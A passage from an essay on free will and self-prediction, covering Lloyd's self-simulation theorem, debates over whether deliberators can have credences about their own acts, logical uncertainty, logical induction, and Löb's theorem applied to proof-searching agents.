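
He thought forecasting in percentages would not help the predictor, because someone forecast to choose a certain way r% of the time could do so (100 − r)% of the time. This strategy fails when r is 50, since the forecast is then correct. To make every forecast wrong, the person needs a rule with a jump in it, such as always choosing that way if the forecast is below 50% and never doing so otherwise.

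Critics also found a gap in the third condition. The predictor has to work out what the person will do, including how she will reconstruct the prediction, and she has to work out the prediction. If each calculation must include every step of the other plus one more, neither can finish, so the theorem may not describe any possible situation. According to I. J. Good (1971), the result depends on speed, because whichever party calculates faster can outwit the other. Speed makes no difference in the case of the machine that reads an announcement, because the forecast has to exist before the machine responds to it.

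Donald MacKay (1960) argued that even if Ada, like most people, doesn't try to defy forecasts, there is no forecast of her own choice that she would be bound to accept. He assumed that coming to believe something changes a person's brain. Suppose a scientist examines Ada's brain and correctly works out that she will order tea if she isn't told the forecast. If she hears the forecast and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state the scientist reasoned from, and the forecast may fail. The scientist could instead look for a forecast that would come true if she believed it. But that forecast is reliable only if she believes it, so she might be right to reject it. MacKay called the choice logically indeterminate for Ada until she makes it.

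This is a difference between Ada's position and the scientist's, but it doesn't give her two possible orders, because the scientist's private forecast was true the whole time. Many true statements would become false if a particular person believed them. For example, "Ada is not thinking about her shoes" may be true now, but she would make it false by considering it.

### The cost of simulating oneself

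The chess program receives no forecast of its move and isn't designed to defy one, but it still can't choose by first simulating its whole decision step by step, even if it has its own code and the position. If the decision takes T steps, the simulation takes at least T, and acting on the result takes at least one more. Since the simulation is part of the decision, T would have to be at least T + 1, so the program never finishes. It could finish if it simulated only the part that compares moves and left out the part that simulates, but it would then be comparing the moves, which is how it decides anyway.

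A faster computer could do the comparison sooner. Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, imagines one that simulates your brain and presents you with your decision before you reach it. He remarks that you could then let it make all your decisions. Lloyd's theorems concern whether some cleverer method could do without the simulation. He assumes that a decider is a physical system, that a computer could in principle simulate its decision process, and that it answers yes-or-no questions. It may be deterministic or use chance. Number all the deciders and all the problems, and put their answers in an endless table that begins like this:

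| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | yes | no | no |
| Decider 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Decider 3 | no | no | yes |

Some deciders never stop calculating, and their entries are marked "fail". Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, so no program can fill in this whole table correctly.

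That result has little bearing on people, who have to order before the café closes. Lloyd therefore sets a limit of T steps, which depends on the lengths of the decider's description and the problem, and counts silence as a no. Every entry is now computable, since we can run the decider for T steps and see what it does. But no general method can always produce the entry within T steps. The proof is a version of one that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965:

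1. Suppose some method finds any entry f(d, k), the answer of decider d to problem k, within the limit.
2. Define a new decider g. Given problem k, it finds f(k, k) and gives the opposite answer. In the table above, it would answer no, yes, no.
3. g also works within the limit, so it is one of the deciders in the table and has a number, which we can also call g.
4. Give g problem number g. The table says that its answer is f(g, g), and its definition says that its answer is the opposite. So there is no such method.

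The third line leaves out the few steps it takes to copy the input and reverse the answer, which a strict proof has to allow for. The idea is the same as in f(x) = 1 − x, except that here a decider reverses its own entry, where before a machine reversed an announcement. Lloyd also applies it to deciders that can simulate others and themselves, and concludes that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself".

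The theorem is weaker than that sentence suggests. It shows only that any method which works for *every* decider must *sometimes* take longer than the decider does. Lloyd also claims that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the decider, but this doesn't follow. A program might calculate a million digits of π, ignore them and answer yes, and anyone who reads its code can see the answer at once. Lloyd himself gives a better counterexample. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he used to study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but his wife always knew he would order the half plate of chile rellenos.

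Ismael thinks that the amount of computing required doesn't matter. Even if Ada could simulate her decision instantly and effortlessly, she could treat the result as new information and do the opposite. The chess program couldn't, because it would play the capture whether or not it received the result beforehand. Ismael's explanation applies only to agents that can respond to a forecast, while Lloyd's also covers those that can't.

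Some recent papers connect agency with computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find out what it will do than to let it run. Azadi's *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) derives conditions for autonomous behaviour from irreducibility, from undecidability of the kind Turing discovered, and from how an agent interacts with its environment. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) distinguishes how hard an act is to foresee from whether earlier causes determine it, and rejects the inference from computational difficulty to agency.

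That separation looks right. A program that repeatedly applies one simple rule to a row of black and white cells can produce patterns that nobody knows how to predict faster than by running it, yet it has no aims and compares nothing. Being hard to predict is therefore not enough for agency, and Azadi's other conditions would have to do most to distinguish agents from such programs. The 2026 paper presents an argument from axioms about agency to the claim that P and NP differ, meaning roughly that some problems with solutions that are quick to check are not quick to solve. Mathematicians have not settled whether that claim is true. But the argument establishes it only if the axioms are true, so it gives no independent reason to believe that the agents they describe exist.

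*Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* also discusses Krumm and Müller's more modest idea of computational sourcehood. Roughly, anything that reproduces a process's behaviour has to contain a representation that preserves the process's structure. Lloyd's wife is no counterexample, because she predicted one order and didn't reproduce his behaviour across every menu. If the idea is correct, a perfect forecaster of Ada would need to run something very like her weighing of tea against coffee. That would be a good reason to call her the source of her order, but it wouldn't show that she could have ordered anything else.

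### Unpredictable, predictable and free

People know in advance that they won't order a drink they hate, so the second step of the fiction answer is false if it means that nobody can ever foresee her own choice. It is true in the weaker sense that no agent has a general method for forecasting all her choices, and an agent who decides by comparing acts can't skip the comparison by forecasting its result. This weaker claim is enough to explain why a planner needs a model in which several outputs are open.

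Ada's inability to predict her own decision doesn't show that several outputs *are* open. The 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π may be impossible for anyone to calculate, but only one digit could be there. The limit also applies only to Ada's own predictions. Lloyd grants that a neuroscientist monitoring her brain might know her decision before she does, although it would still be undecided from her point of view. He leaves readers to decide whether his theorems justify a central feature of free will or explain an illusion. The "Turing test" in his title is a set of four questions that a decider asks itself, about whether it reasons, can simulate itself and can predict its decisions. A decider that passes is likely to *believe* it is free, and Lloyd thinks a computer's operating system could pass.

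Limits on prediction may not address what worries people about determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* compares the worry to the thought that we are marionettes. We are alarmed that the strings exist, whether or not any demon or god can use them to predict what we will do.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks freedom would require a strong form of unpredictability, in which nobody could forecast a person's choices, or even give reliable probabilities for them, with the best measurements physics allows. A radioactive atom isn't unpredictable in this sense, because physicists know the probability that it will decay. Ada isn't either if a scanner could read her brain and forecast her order, even if she doesn't know what she will order. The theorems about self-prediction therefore can't establish freedom in Aaronson's sense, which depends on what physics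 allows an outsider to find out.

List disagrees, and gives the example of a teetotaller. Anyone who knows her can predict that she will refuse a drink, but List says that her refusal is free. In the notation of the contrary machine, let 0 stand for refusing. Her response to any announcement x is f(x) = 0, so an announcement of 0 is correct even if she hears it and agrees with it.

List replies to Aaronson's view by distinguishing two kinds of explanation, both of which can support predictions. A dynamical explanation uses laws that describe how a system moves from one state to the next. Astronomers use such laws to predict the position of Mars, which has no options. In an intentional explanation, we identify an agent's options, suppose that she considers them in some way, and pick out the one that makes sense given her beliefs and goals. The teetotaller's friends predict her refusal from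 her reasons. They assume that she could take the glass and that she has decided not to drink, so their success is hardly evidence that she couldn't take it.

This seems right about the friends, because if being predictable from their reasons made people unfree, they would become less free as they became clearer about what they wanted. Aaronson's scanner is a harder case, because it would forecast her refusal from the physical state of her brain without using her reasons. List can say, as he does about Ada's microstate, that the friends' explanation is still the right one for a question about what she could do. Aaronson could accept that some choices are predictable and require only that others are not. They would still disagree about whether a forecast from her atoms would show that she couldn't have taken the glass. The theorems about self-prediction don't address that, because the scanner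 is not predicting itself.

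## Whether a chooser may know what she will choose

The limits on self-prediction don't rule out ordinary self-knowledge. Suppose Ada has bought lunch at the same café on three hundred working days. The menu has always included buttermilk and she has never ordered it, so she knows she won't order it today. If choosing well means comparing everything on the menu, she has to treat ordering buttermilk as an open option even though she knows she won't do it.

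In *Free Will* (2008), the economist and decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa turns this into a contradiction between two demands of rationality. A rational chooser compares the acts available to her, so she has to treat each as possible. A rational learner draws conclusions from what she observes, including her own behaviour, so she notices which acts she never performs. Anyone who meets both demands ends up considering worlds she knows to be impossible. The argument doesn't assume determinism, since Ada could learn the same thing about herself in a world where some events happen by chance.

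Gilboa proposes that she suspend this knowledge while she decides. He therefore calls free will an illusion, but one that rational decisions require. This is close to the fiction answer, except that the fiction answer starts from something the agent can't know, while Gilboa starts from something she knows but must set aside.

Gilboa's *Can Free Choice Be Known?* raises a similar problem about games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Some theorists argue that rational and identical players should cooperate because they will choose alike. Yet to see that defecting is better whatever the other player does, a player has to consider outcomes in which the two choose differently. Gilboa takes the example as a warning to theorists not to build knowledge of one's own choice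 into their models, and his warning does not depend on whether cooperating is rational.

The contradiction depends on what "impossible" means. Three hundred refusals make it very unlikely that Ada will order buttermilk, but they don't show that she is unable to. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, points out that you can be certain you will choose the red wine and still be able to choose the white. If buttermilk is impossible only in the sense that ordering it conflicts with what Ada knows, she can consider it without contradicting herself, just as she can consider what would have happened if she had missed her train this morning. This leaves the part of Gilboa's puzzle about whether someone who knows what she will do can still be deciding whether to do it.

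### The betting argument

Some decision theorists go further than Gilboa and deny that an agent has any probabilities for her own acts (option-credences) while she deliberates. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction." Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes this view from the weaker claim that she can't be certain, while deliberating, whether she will perform a given option.

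The best-known argument for the stronger claim concerns bets. Decision theorists often measure a person's credence by the price she would pay for a bet. If her credence in rain is 0.7, she should pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains. Suppose Ada prefers tea to coffee, and the difference is worth 50 cents to her. A friend offers to sell her a bet for 40 cents that pays $1 if she orders coffee. She can buy the bet, order coffee and gain 60 cents, which more than makes up for missing her tea. She may accept even if, before the offer, she was almost sure she would order tea. The price she would pay reflects what it would take to make her order coffee, not how likely she thought she was to order it.

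Varying the price and the prize makes the problem worse:

| Price | Prize | Price ÷ prize | Gain if she orders coffee | Does she buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | $1 | 0.4 | 60 cents | yes |
| 20 cents | 50 cents | 0.4 | 30 cents | no |
| 60 cents | $1 | 0.6 | 40 cents | no |
| $1.20 | $2 | 0.6 | 80 cents | yes |

If Ada's bets revealed a credence, she would accept a bet whenever the ratio in the third column was below that credence and refuse whenever it was above. But she accepts one bet and refuses another at each ratio, because her choice depends only on whether the gain exceeds 50 cents. Wolfgang Spohn made an argument of this kind in 1977 and concluded that people have no probabilities for their own acts.

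Rabinowicz objects that buying the bet isn't the same as deciding to order coffee. If Ada doubts that she will follow through, she may refuse to risk her 40 cents. The table therefore depends on her being certain that she will do whatever is best for her. If she can also work out what is best, she is certain what she will do. But defenders of the argument deny that a deliberator can be certain of that.

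The argument doesn't need this certainty if the offer makes Ada more likely to order coffee, because then the measurement changes what it was supposed to measure. But a bet on what she will order next month might change her behaviour too, and Levi accepts that people have credences about their future choices. Rabinowicz and Hájek both conclude that bets are a poor measure of such credences, not that the credences don't exist. Hájek is confident every evening that he will fall asleep. If he could win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying and his confidence would drop, but he plainly has a credence before anyone offers him the bet.

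Rabinowicz also designs a bet that avoids this side effect. Ada promises to buy or sell a bet on coffee at a stated price, whichever the other party demands, and she has no idea which it will be. The promise gives her no motive to order coffee, since ordering it would gain her money if she had bought the bet and lose her money if she had sold it. Suppose her credence that she will order coffee is 0.3, and the bet pays $1. At a price of 40 cents she would lose 10 cents on average if she had to buy, so she will refuse if she judges the promise by its worse side. At 20 cents she would lose the same amount on average if she had to sell. She accepts only at 30 cents, which matches her credence. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever this uncertain about what the other party will demand, so nobody could rely on the test in practice. Still, it shows that a credence about one's own act could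 be connected to betting in some way.

### Levi's argument that nothing would be left to choose

Levi considers a bet on the act that Ada prefers, ordering tea. If she can order tea with or without the bet, she should be willing to pay up to $1 for a bet that pays $1 if she orders tea, because she can order it and get her dollar back. If her credence equals her betting rate, she must be certain that she will order tea. Levi also holds that an act isn't an option for someone who is certain that she won't perform it. Coffee then isn't an option for Ada, and by the same reasoning, no inferior act is an option in any decision. The principles of rational choice would never rule anything out, since only the best acts would be available. To avoid this result, Levi gives up option-credences.

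Rabinowicz objects that Ada's willingness to both order tea and take the bet doesn't show that she would take the bet considered alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he might fail to change lanes. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that the offer gives Ada more combinations to choose from, and that if she has to consider the bet apart from her choice of drink, she is no longer deliberating about the drink. He adds that having option-credences is not incoherent, but claims that they can't be used to calculate expected values in the decision at hand, and that without this use they serve no purpose.

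Hájek has a more damaging objection. He doubts that rational people must be certain of their own rationality, but even if Ada is certain that she will choose the best drink, she may not yet know which one is best. She deliberates to find out, and until she finishes, both drinks remain serious possibilities for her. Levi might answer that an ideally rational agent sees at once which option is best, but as Hájek says, such an agent wouldn't deliberate at all. That seems right, so Levi's argument doesn't apply to bounded reasoners, the only agents who need to deliberate.

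### Whether self-predictions have any use

In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn now argues mainly from simplicity. To decide, Ada needs to know what each drink would lead to and how much she would like the results, but not how likely she is to order each one. Once she has judged tea the best option, she can easily predict that she will order it, but the prediction follows from her decision and plays no part in making it. Spohn therefore leaves probabilities for acts out of his models, but only for the acts currently under consideration.

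The formula for expected utility seems to support Spohn, because it uses Ada's credence in each outcome *given* an act, but not her credence in the act itself. Hájek points out that the usual definition of conditional credence, Cr(O | X) = Cr(O and X) / Cr(X), does include her credence in the act. But Rabinowicz thinks an agent could have the conditional credence without the other two, and Hájek would rather treat conditional credences as basic. So Spohn appears to be right about simple decisions.

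His position is weaker when an agent's choice is evidence about the situation she faces. In a standard example, a man can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is already waiting in the city where he was forecast to go. If the forecast is 90% reliable and his credence in going to Aleppo is 0.75, his credence that Death is in Aleppo should be 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. Damascus looks safer, so he starts to favour it. But when his credence in going to Aleppo has fallen to 0.25, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.7 that Death is in Damascus, and Aleppo looks safer. The two cities look equally safe only when his credence in going to each is ½.

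Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which an agent repeatedly raises her credence in whichever options look better than the mixture of options given by her current credences. On his account, deliberating consists mostly of revising these credences. The model shows that an agent's predictions about her own choice can affect which act looks best, whether or not people should decide this way. Rabinowicz mentions a more everyday use for such predictions. If Ada thinks it very unlikely that she will order buttermilk, she can skip thinking about it.

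Spohn's principle, with some assumptions about how causes relate to probabilities, implies that the acts in a decision model have no causes. The model omits any arrows that point to those acts in a full causal graph, just as an intervention would remove them. Spohn concludes that acts are free from the agent's point of view, although an observer can correctly say that they have causes and may even be determined.

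He anticipates the complaint that the agent's picture is just the observer's picture with some arrows removed. He replies that neither picture is more basic, because psychologists have to refer to how people *ought* to decide to explain what they do, and so need the agent's point of view. He adds that even Laplace's all-knowing demon would need it to understand what people mean when they argue about what to do. This may be true, but an observer can use a theory of rational choice and still keep the arrows that lead to Ada's order. The importance of norms in psychology does not make her act uncaused in any sense except that her model omits its causes.

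### How far the dispute is about words

Hájek also argues directly for option-credences. Suppose you are choosing between jobs at two universities, and one of the deans raises your salary offer by $10,000. You will naturally think you are more likely to accept that job, even though you are still deliberating. If deliberation removed such credences, a credence you had last week would disappear when you started to deliberate and come back when you finished, although you had learned nothing that justified either change. You would also lose credences about other things. A man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq may be sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. He then couldn't have a credence that she will worry, since it would give him one about his own choice.

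Huw Price defended the view that Hájek attacks, arguing that from the agent's own perspective there is no evidence about what she will choose, and that her authority over the choice overrides anyone's prediction. Hájek answers that she has plenty of evidence, including her past choices and a leaning towards the red wine too slight for anyone else to detect. If she has special authority about what she will do, that gives her more reason to have a credence about it.

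Price later suggested that deliberators may have such credences in a muted form, so that they don't influence the decision. Hájek regards this as a retreat. But Katia Vavova, in a reply to Hájek, describes the view as a claim about what evidence it is rational to take into account while deliberating. Someone may have a credence and still set it aside when deciding.

The decision theorist James Joyce also rejects the view that deliberation crowds out prediction. Yang Liu and Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) that such disagreements are often terminological. They say the view is correct on a model derived from Frank Ramsey's work, which defines credences by how they are measured, but false on a trivial extension of that model. They argue that Joyce's rejection depends on how he uses words such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief", and that it hides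 an underlying agreement.

This diagnosis fits Ada's bets. Both sides can accept that she has expectations, even though her bets on coffee don't measure them. She has a credence about coffee if "credence" means a degree of confidence, but not if it means a betting rate. But changing the vocabulary won't settle whether she can still be deciding when she is *certain* what she will order.

### What a deliberator has to believe

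Van Inwagen, who devised the consequence argument, thinks that anyone who deliberates about an act must believe that it is possible for her to perform it. If so, determinists contradict themselves whenever they make a decision. He imagines a man in a room with two doors. The man believes that one is locked but doesn't know which. He can deliberate about which handle to try, but not about which door to leave by. A determinist seems to be in a similar position, since she thinks that only one of the acts she is considering is possible and doesn't know which.

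Tomis Kapitan proposed a weaker condition, which he called the presumption of open alternatives. Roughly, a deliberator presumes that each act is open relative to what she believes. Alison Fernandes (2016) explains in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* that, on his view, an agent believes she is free in deliberation only if she takes herself to be ignorant of which option she will choose. A determinist can presume this and will usually be right. On its own, though, the condition doesn't explain the case of the two doors, because the man in that case doesn't know which door he will leave by either.

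Derk Pereboom combined an openness condition with an efficacy condition. Ada must not be certain which act she will perform, and she must believe that if she judged an act to be best, she would normally perform it as a result. The man in the room doesn't believe this about both doors, because one would stay shut whatever he decided. Ada can believe it about both tea and coffee even if she thinks the state of her brain already determines which she will judge best. On Dana Nelkin's view, a deliberator must believe that her own deliberation will explain which act she performs, and deliberation can explain this even if it has causes of its own.

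A determinist can therefore deliberate without contradicting herself. Van Inwagen's example shows that people don't deliberate about a result they think they can't control, but it doesn't show that deliberation requires a false belief.

### Ignorance or freedom from the evidence

Fernandes asks why our options *seem* open to us while we deliberate, and distinguishes two kinds of answer that philosophers often treat as one. Levi and Kapitan hold that options seem open because the agent's evidence doesn't settle what she will decide, whereas David Velleman, Joyce and Ismael hold that they seem open because she can decide against her evidence, however strong it is.

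Velleman's theory treats decisions as beliefs that make themselves true. Fernandes's example is Tamsin, who is wondering whether to go to bed or stay up reading. Velleman thinks that people have a standing desire to know what they are doing, which gives them an extra motive to do whatever they expect to do. If Tamsin's other motives are fairly evenly balanced, believing that she will go to bed may be enough to make her go, and the same is true of staying up. She can form either belief knowing that it will come true, so Velleman says that she is entitled to form either, even if the rest of her evidence conclusively favours one of them. For Joyce and Ismael, a decision is a belief about itself, and it makes itself true much as saying "I promise" makes a promise.

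Fernandes objects that these theories give people the same freedom over beliefs that have nothing to do with deciding. Suppose Tamsin's partner tells her that she will go to bed. She trusts him and comes to expect it, and this expectation leads her to go. By Velleman's standard she was free to form this belief, even though she simply believed what her partner told her.

Fernandes also denies that you are justified in forming a belief just because it would be justified once you had formed it. Tamsin finds out which present her son Carlo expects from Santa, and buys it. Carlo has noticed only that he always gets the present he expects. If he believed that he was getting a toy bear, he would be right. But that doesn't entitle him to believe it now, rather than believing that he is getting a train, even if he learns what his mother has been doing. Fernandes suspects that the theories of Velleman,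 Joyce and Ismael are attractive only if we assume that people seem able to believe things at will, which is as puzzling as the apparent freedom that the theories were meant to explain.

She finds ignorance a more promising explanation, though she doesn't defend it in full. Her version requires only that the agent's beliefs not rule out any of her options, so Tamsin may think it 80% likely that she will go to bed, and may plan accordingly.

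These objections are persuasive against the rival theories, but they don't show that deliberation requires ignorance. Fernandes accepts that, on an ignorance account, Tamsin can't deliberate about going to bed if a reliable forecast has convinced her that she will. This looks too strict. Suppose her partner makes the forecast because he knows how she weighs sleep against a good book. He is relying on her to weigh them, so she would be confused if she took his forecast as a reason not to. She can believe him and still work out whether to go to bed, just as Lloyd could have gone on studying the menu after his wife told him what he would order. If her partner makes the forecast because he has locked the book away, deliberation is pointless, because her decision would make no difference.

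A defender of the ignorance account could say that Tamsin is never completely certain, or that she is only checking a decision she has already made. That may well describe most real cases, and people who are deciding usually don't know what they will choose. But the two forecasts could make her equally certain, and only one of them gives her a reason to stop deliberating. To deliberate, she seems to need only to regard the question as unsettled and to believe that her decision will make a difference.

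Gilboa's advice to suspend self-knowledge is sensible on this reading, but it doesn't make free will an illusion. A juror who disregards inadmissible evidence still knows what she heard and doesn't have to believe it is false. Similarly, if Ada's doctor recommends buttermilk, Ada can compare it with tea without forgetting that she has turned buttermilk down three hundred times.

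## Reasoning about what has not yet been ruled out

Even if Ada is sure she won't order buttermilk, she can imagine ordering it without contradicting anything she knows about the café. It is harder for a program that has access to its own code to suppose that it will produce a different output, because its code and input together imply only one, and any other is mathematically impossible. Possible worlds are the usual tool for thinking about what might happen, but that code produces the same output from that input in all of them.

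### Small worlds

Possible worlds are too big to use in ordinary decisions, since nobody could describe even one completely. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which set out the standard theory of decision under uncertainty, the statistician Leonard Savage instead used "small worlds", which leave out most of the detail. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten.

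| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

Each column groups together many possible worlds, which differ in things like the weather and the result of the next election. The cook ignores these differences because they don't affect the omelette. Without this grouping, she would have to plan the rest of her life before she could crack an egg. Savage admitted that he had no exact rule for choosing a small world and thought it might always take judgment. If a guest may be allergic to eggs, a table that leaves this out could lead the cook to a bad decision.

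In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold the whole game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but he always knows how a given game would respond to a given input. Emmy is part of the environment she acts on and smaller than it, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of even one way it might be. Small worlds let Emmy use smaller models, but unlike Alexei, she can still be unsure of facts that follow from what she already knows.

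### Why the standard model excludes doubt about mathematics

In the standard model, a person knows a claim if it is true at every world compatible with her information. This has a consequence that is easy to derive:

1. Suppose Ada knows p, and p logically implies q.
2. Since she knows p, p is true at every world compatible with her information.
3. Since p implies q, q is true at every world where p is true.
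4. So q is true at every world compatible with her information, which means that she knows q.

Ada is therefore logically omniscient, meaning that she believes every logical consequence of what she believes. She also believes every mathematical truth without needing a premise, because mathematical truths hold at every world. If the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 7, she already knows it. If she knows the chess program's code and the position, she knows which move it will make, however long the search would take her.

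The model treats credences in the same way. Ada's credence in a claim is the total weight she gives to the worlds where it is true, so her credence that the digit is 7 must be 1. Suppose someone offers her a ticket for 50 pence that pays £10 if the digit is 7. A sensible person who can't calculate the digit would treat all ten possibilities as equally likely, value the ticket at £1 and buy it. According to the model, Ada should be willing to pay anything up to £10. Savage himself noted this problem in 1967, remarking that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π could fully comply with his theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

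Ada could draw a small world with ten columns, one for each digit, and find it useful. But while the cook's table is a simplified picture of ways things could be, nine of Ada's columns would contain no possible worlds.

### Worlds where the arithmetic is wrong

Jaakko Hintikka, who had developed the possible-worlds account of knowledge, argued in 1975 that the model should include impossible worlds. If there is a world for each digit, Ada can give each a weight of 0.1 and price the ticket correctly. But we may then no longer learn anything from the model about how she reasons. If worlds can be arbitrary collections of claims, one of them contains "it is raining and it is cold" but not "it is raining", so the model allows Ada to believe the first without the second.

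Hintikka therefore wanted only worlds whose impossibility is hard to detect, and he found them in work by Veikko Rantala. Rantala pictured the evaluation of a sentence with "every" and "some" as a series of draws from an urn. The urn's contents stay the same in an ordinary world, but in some of Rantala's worlds they change between draws. Someone who considers only sentences that need one or two draws won't notice a change at the fifth, so the world looks possible to her. A better reasoner considers sentences that need more draws and can exclude more of these worlds.

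Jens Christian Bjerring argued in 2013 that this middle way is unstable. Suppose we require only that each world be complete, so that every claim or its negation is true there, and that it contain no blatant contradictions. This means that no axiom is false at a world, and neither is any conclusion that follows by one elementary step from premises true there. Now take a proof of any length. Its first line is an axiom, so it is true at every such world. Each later line is an axiom or follows by one elementary step from earlier lines, so it is true there too. Every theorem is therefore true at every such world, and Ada is omniscient again.

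The argument is convincing because a long computation is just a series of easy steps. One way to avoid its conclusion is to drop completeness and let a world leave some claims undecided. In such a world, the digit of π could be 3 while the middle steps of the calculation are undecided. But then Ada's credences in a claim and its negation may add up to less than 1, and the usual rules for betting and expected utility don't apply without changes.

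In a 1988 paper, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern kept possible worlds but added a second condition for belief. They distinguished implicit beliefs, which the standard model assigns, from explicit beliefs, which are the implicit beliefs that the person is also "aware" of. If being aware of a claim means having the concepts it uses, this explains why someone who has never heard of π has no explicit belief about its digits, but not why Ada has none while she is looking at the ticket. If it means being able to work out within a certain time whether the claim is true, the model correctly gives Ada no explicit belief about the digit. But she still implicitly believes that it is 7, and there is no world where it is 3, so the model can't represent her as thinking that it is *probably* not 7.

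### Prices for unproved theorems

In 2016, Garrabrant and four colleagues took another approach, called logical induction. It treats probabilities as prices in a market rather than as weights on worlds. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and the share's price serves as the claim's probability. The traders are all the computer programs that run reasonably fast, and they look for patterns in the prices. The method sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

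This condition implies that, over time, the price of a provable claim tends to $1 and the price of a disprovable claim tends to zero. If a fast program can generate a list of theorems, prices eventually become high for each new theorem on the list, even if its proof is much too long to find in the time available. For remote digits of π in which no fast program can find a pattern, the price of "it is 7" settles near 10 cents, because a trader could otherwise profit by repeatedly betting against the price. Ada's reaction to the ticket was therefore right, and doubt about mathematics is compatible with orderly reasoning.

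The probability the method gives a claim may be badly wrong for a long time, since the guarantees concern what happens as the computing time grows without limit. The known algorithm is also far too slow to run. The method gives an agent choosing between acts a probability for each claim and combination of claims, but it doesn't determine what would be the case if a false claim were true. As the agent learns which act it performs, the probability it gives to the others falls towards zero, and it gets less and less evidence about what they lead to.

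### An agent that proves what it will do

Demski and Garrabrant discuss a decision that should be very easy. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. If it knows its own code and is logically omniscient, it gives the act it won't take a probability of zero. Suppose it will take the $10. To find the expected value of taking the $5, it has to divide the probability of "I take the $5 and get $5" by the probability of "I take the $5", which gives 0/0.

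An agent could avoid the division by using proofs. Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* describes a deterministic program, world(), that contains and calls another deterministic program, agent(), and returns a payoff. The agent has the code of both. It searches for proofs, up to a certain length, that "agent() = a implies world() = u", and then performs the act a with the largest u it has found. In the example with the bills, it is easy to prove from the code of world() that taking the $5 implies getting $5 and that taking the $10 implies getting $10, so the agent takes the $10.

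In the agent's logic, "A implies B" is true whenever A is false. The agent does not take the $5, so it is true that taking the $5 implies getting a million dollars. Slepnev explains that the agent never proves this, because if it did, it would take the $5 and receive only $5, and its logic would have proved a falsehood. The theorem with the largest payoff is never true merely because its first half is false, since the agent makes that half true by acting on the theorem. As long as the agent's logic proves only truths and the search is long enough to find the two easy theorems, the agent gets at least $10.

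Slepnev concludes that a deterministic program with perfect knowledge of itself can consider several acts and never notice that all but one are inconsistent with its code. He calls this a workable concept of "could", and in the comments he agrees that it can be seen as a formal version of Yudkowsky's account of free will. A companion post, *Controlling Constant Programs*, stresses how odd it is that the agent in a sense controls the output of world(), which is fixed because world() takes no inputs.

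The result does less to explain "would". One commenter pointed out that Slepnev's argument guarantees the theorem about the act the agent performs, but gives no similar meaning to the theorem about the act it rejects. "If I take the $5, I get $5" is true because the agent doesn't take the $5, and it would be true with any other payoff. Its only clear role is in the agent's proof search. Someone who holds the merely pragmatic view of options could accept that, but then whether the agent chooses well depends on which of these trivially true claims it happens to prove.

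### Löb's theorem and the $5 bill

The danger comes from proofs that make their own conclusions true. *AI cooperation in practice*, by Cousin it (Slepnev's online name), gives a small program as an example. The program looks for a proof that it returns 1, and returns 1 if the search succeeds. Otherwise it does the same for 2, then 3, and returns 0 if every search fails. The program returns 1, though one might expect 0 because there seems to be no reason for it to return anything else.

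The explanation is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P mean that P is provable in some formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. According to Löb's theorem, if the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Suppose the system proves □P → P. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".
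2. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too. The system can also check the proof of L and so prove that L is provable. It can combine these two results to prove P. So □L → □P.
3. From this and the supposition in line 1, □L → P.
4. That is what L states, so the system has now proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and by line 3 the system proves P.

Let P be the statement that the small program returns 1. If P is provable, the program will find the proof and return 1, which makes P true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.

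Demski and Garrabrant apply the theorem to an agent slightly different from Slepnev's. This agent looks for a proof of any statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds such a proof with x larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is larger than 0, and takes the $5.
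2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the code, so the system can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The argument contains no mistake. The agent believes that if it takes the $10, it will get nothing. Because it acts on this belief, it never takes the $10 and never gets evidence against the belief. The belief is also true in the logician's sense, since an if-then statement counts as true when its "if" part is false. Demski and Garrabrant call such a claim a spurious counterfactual.

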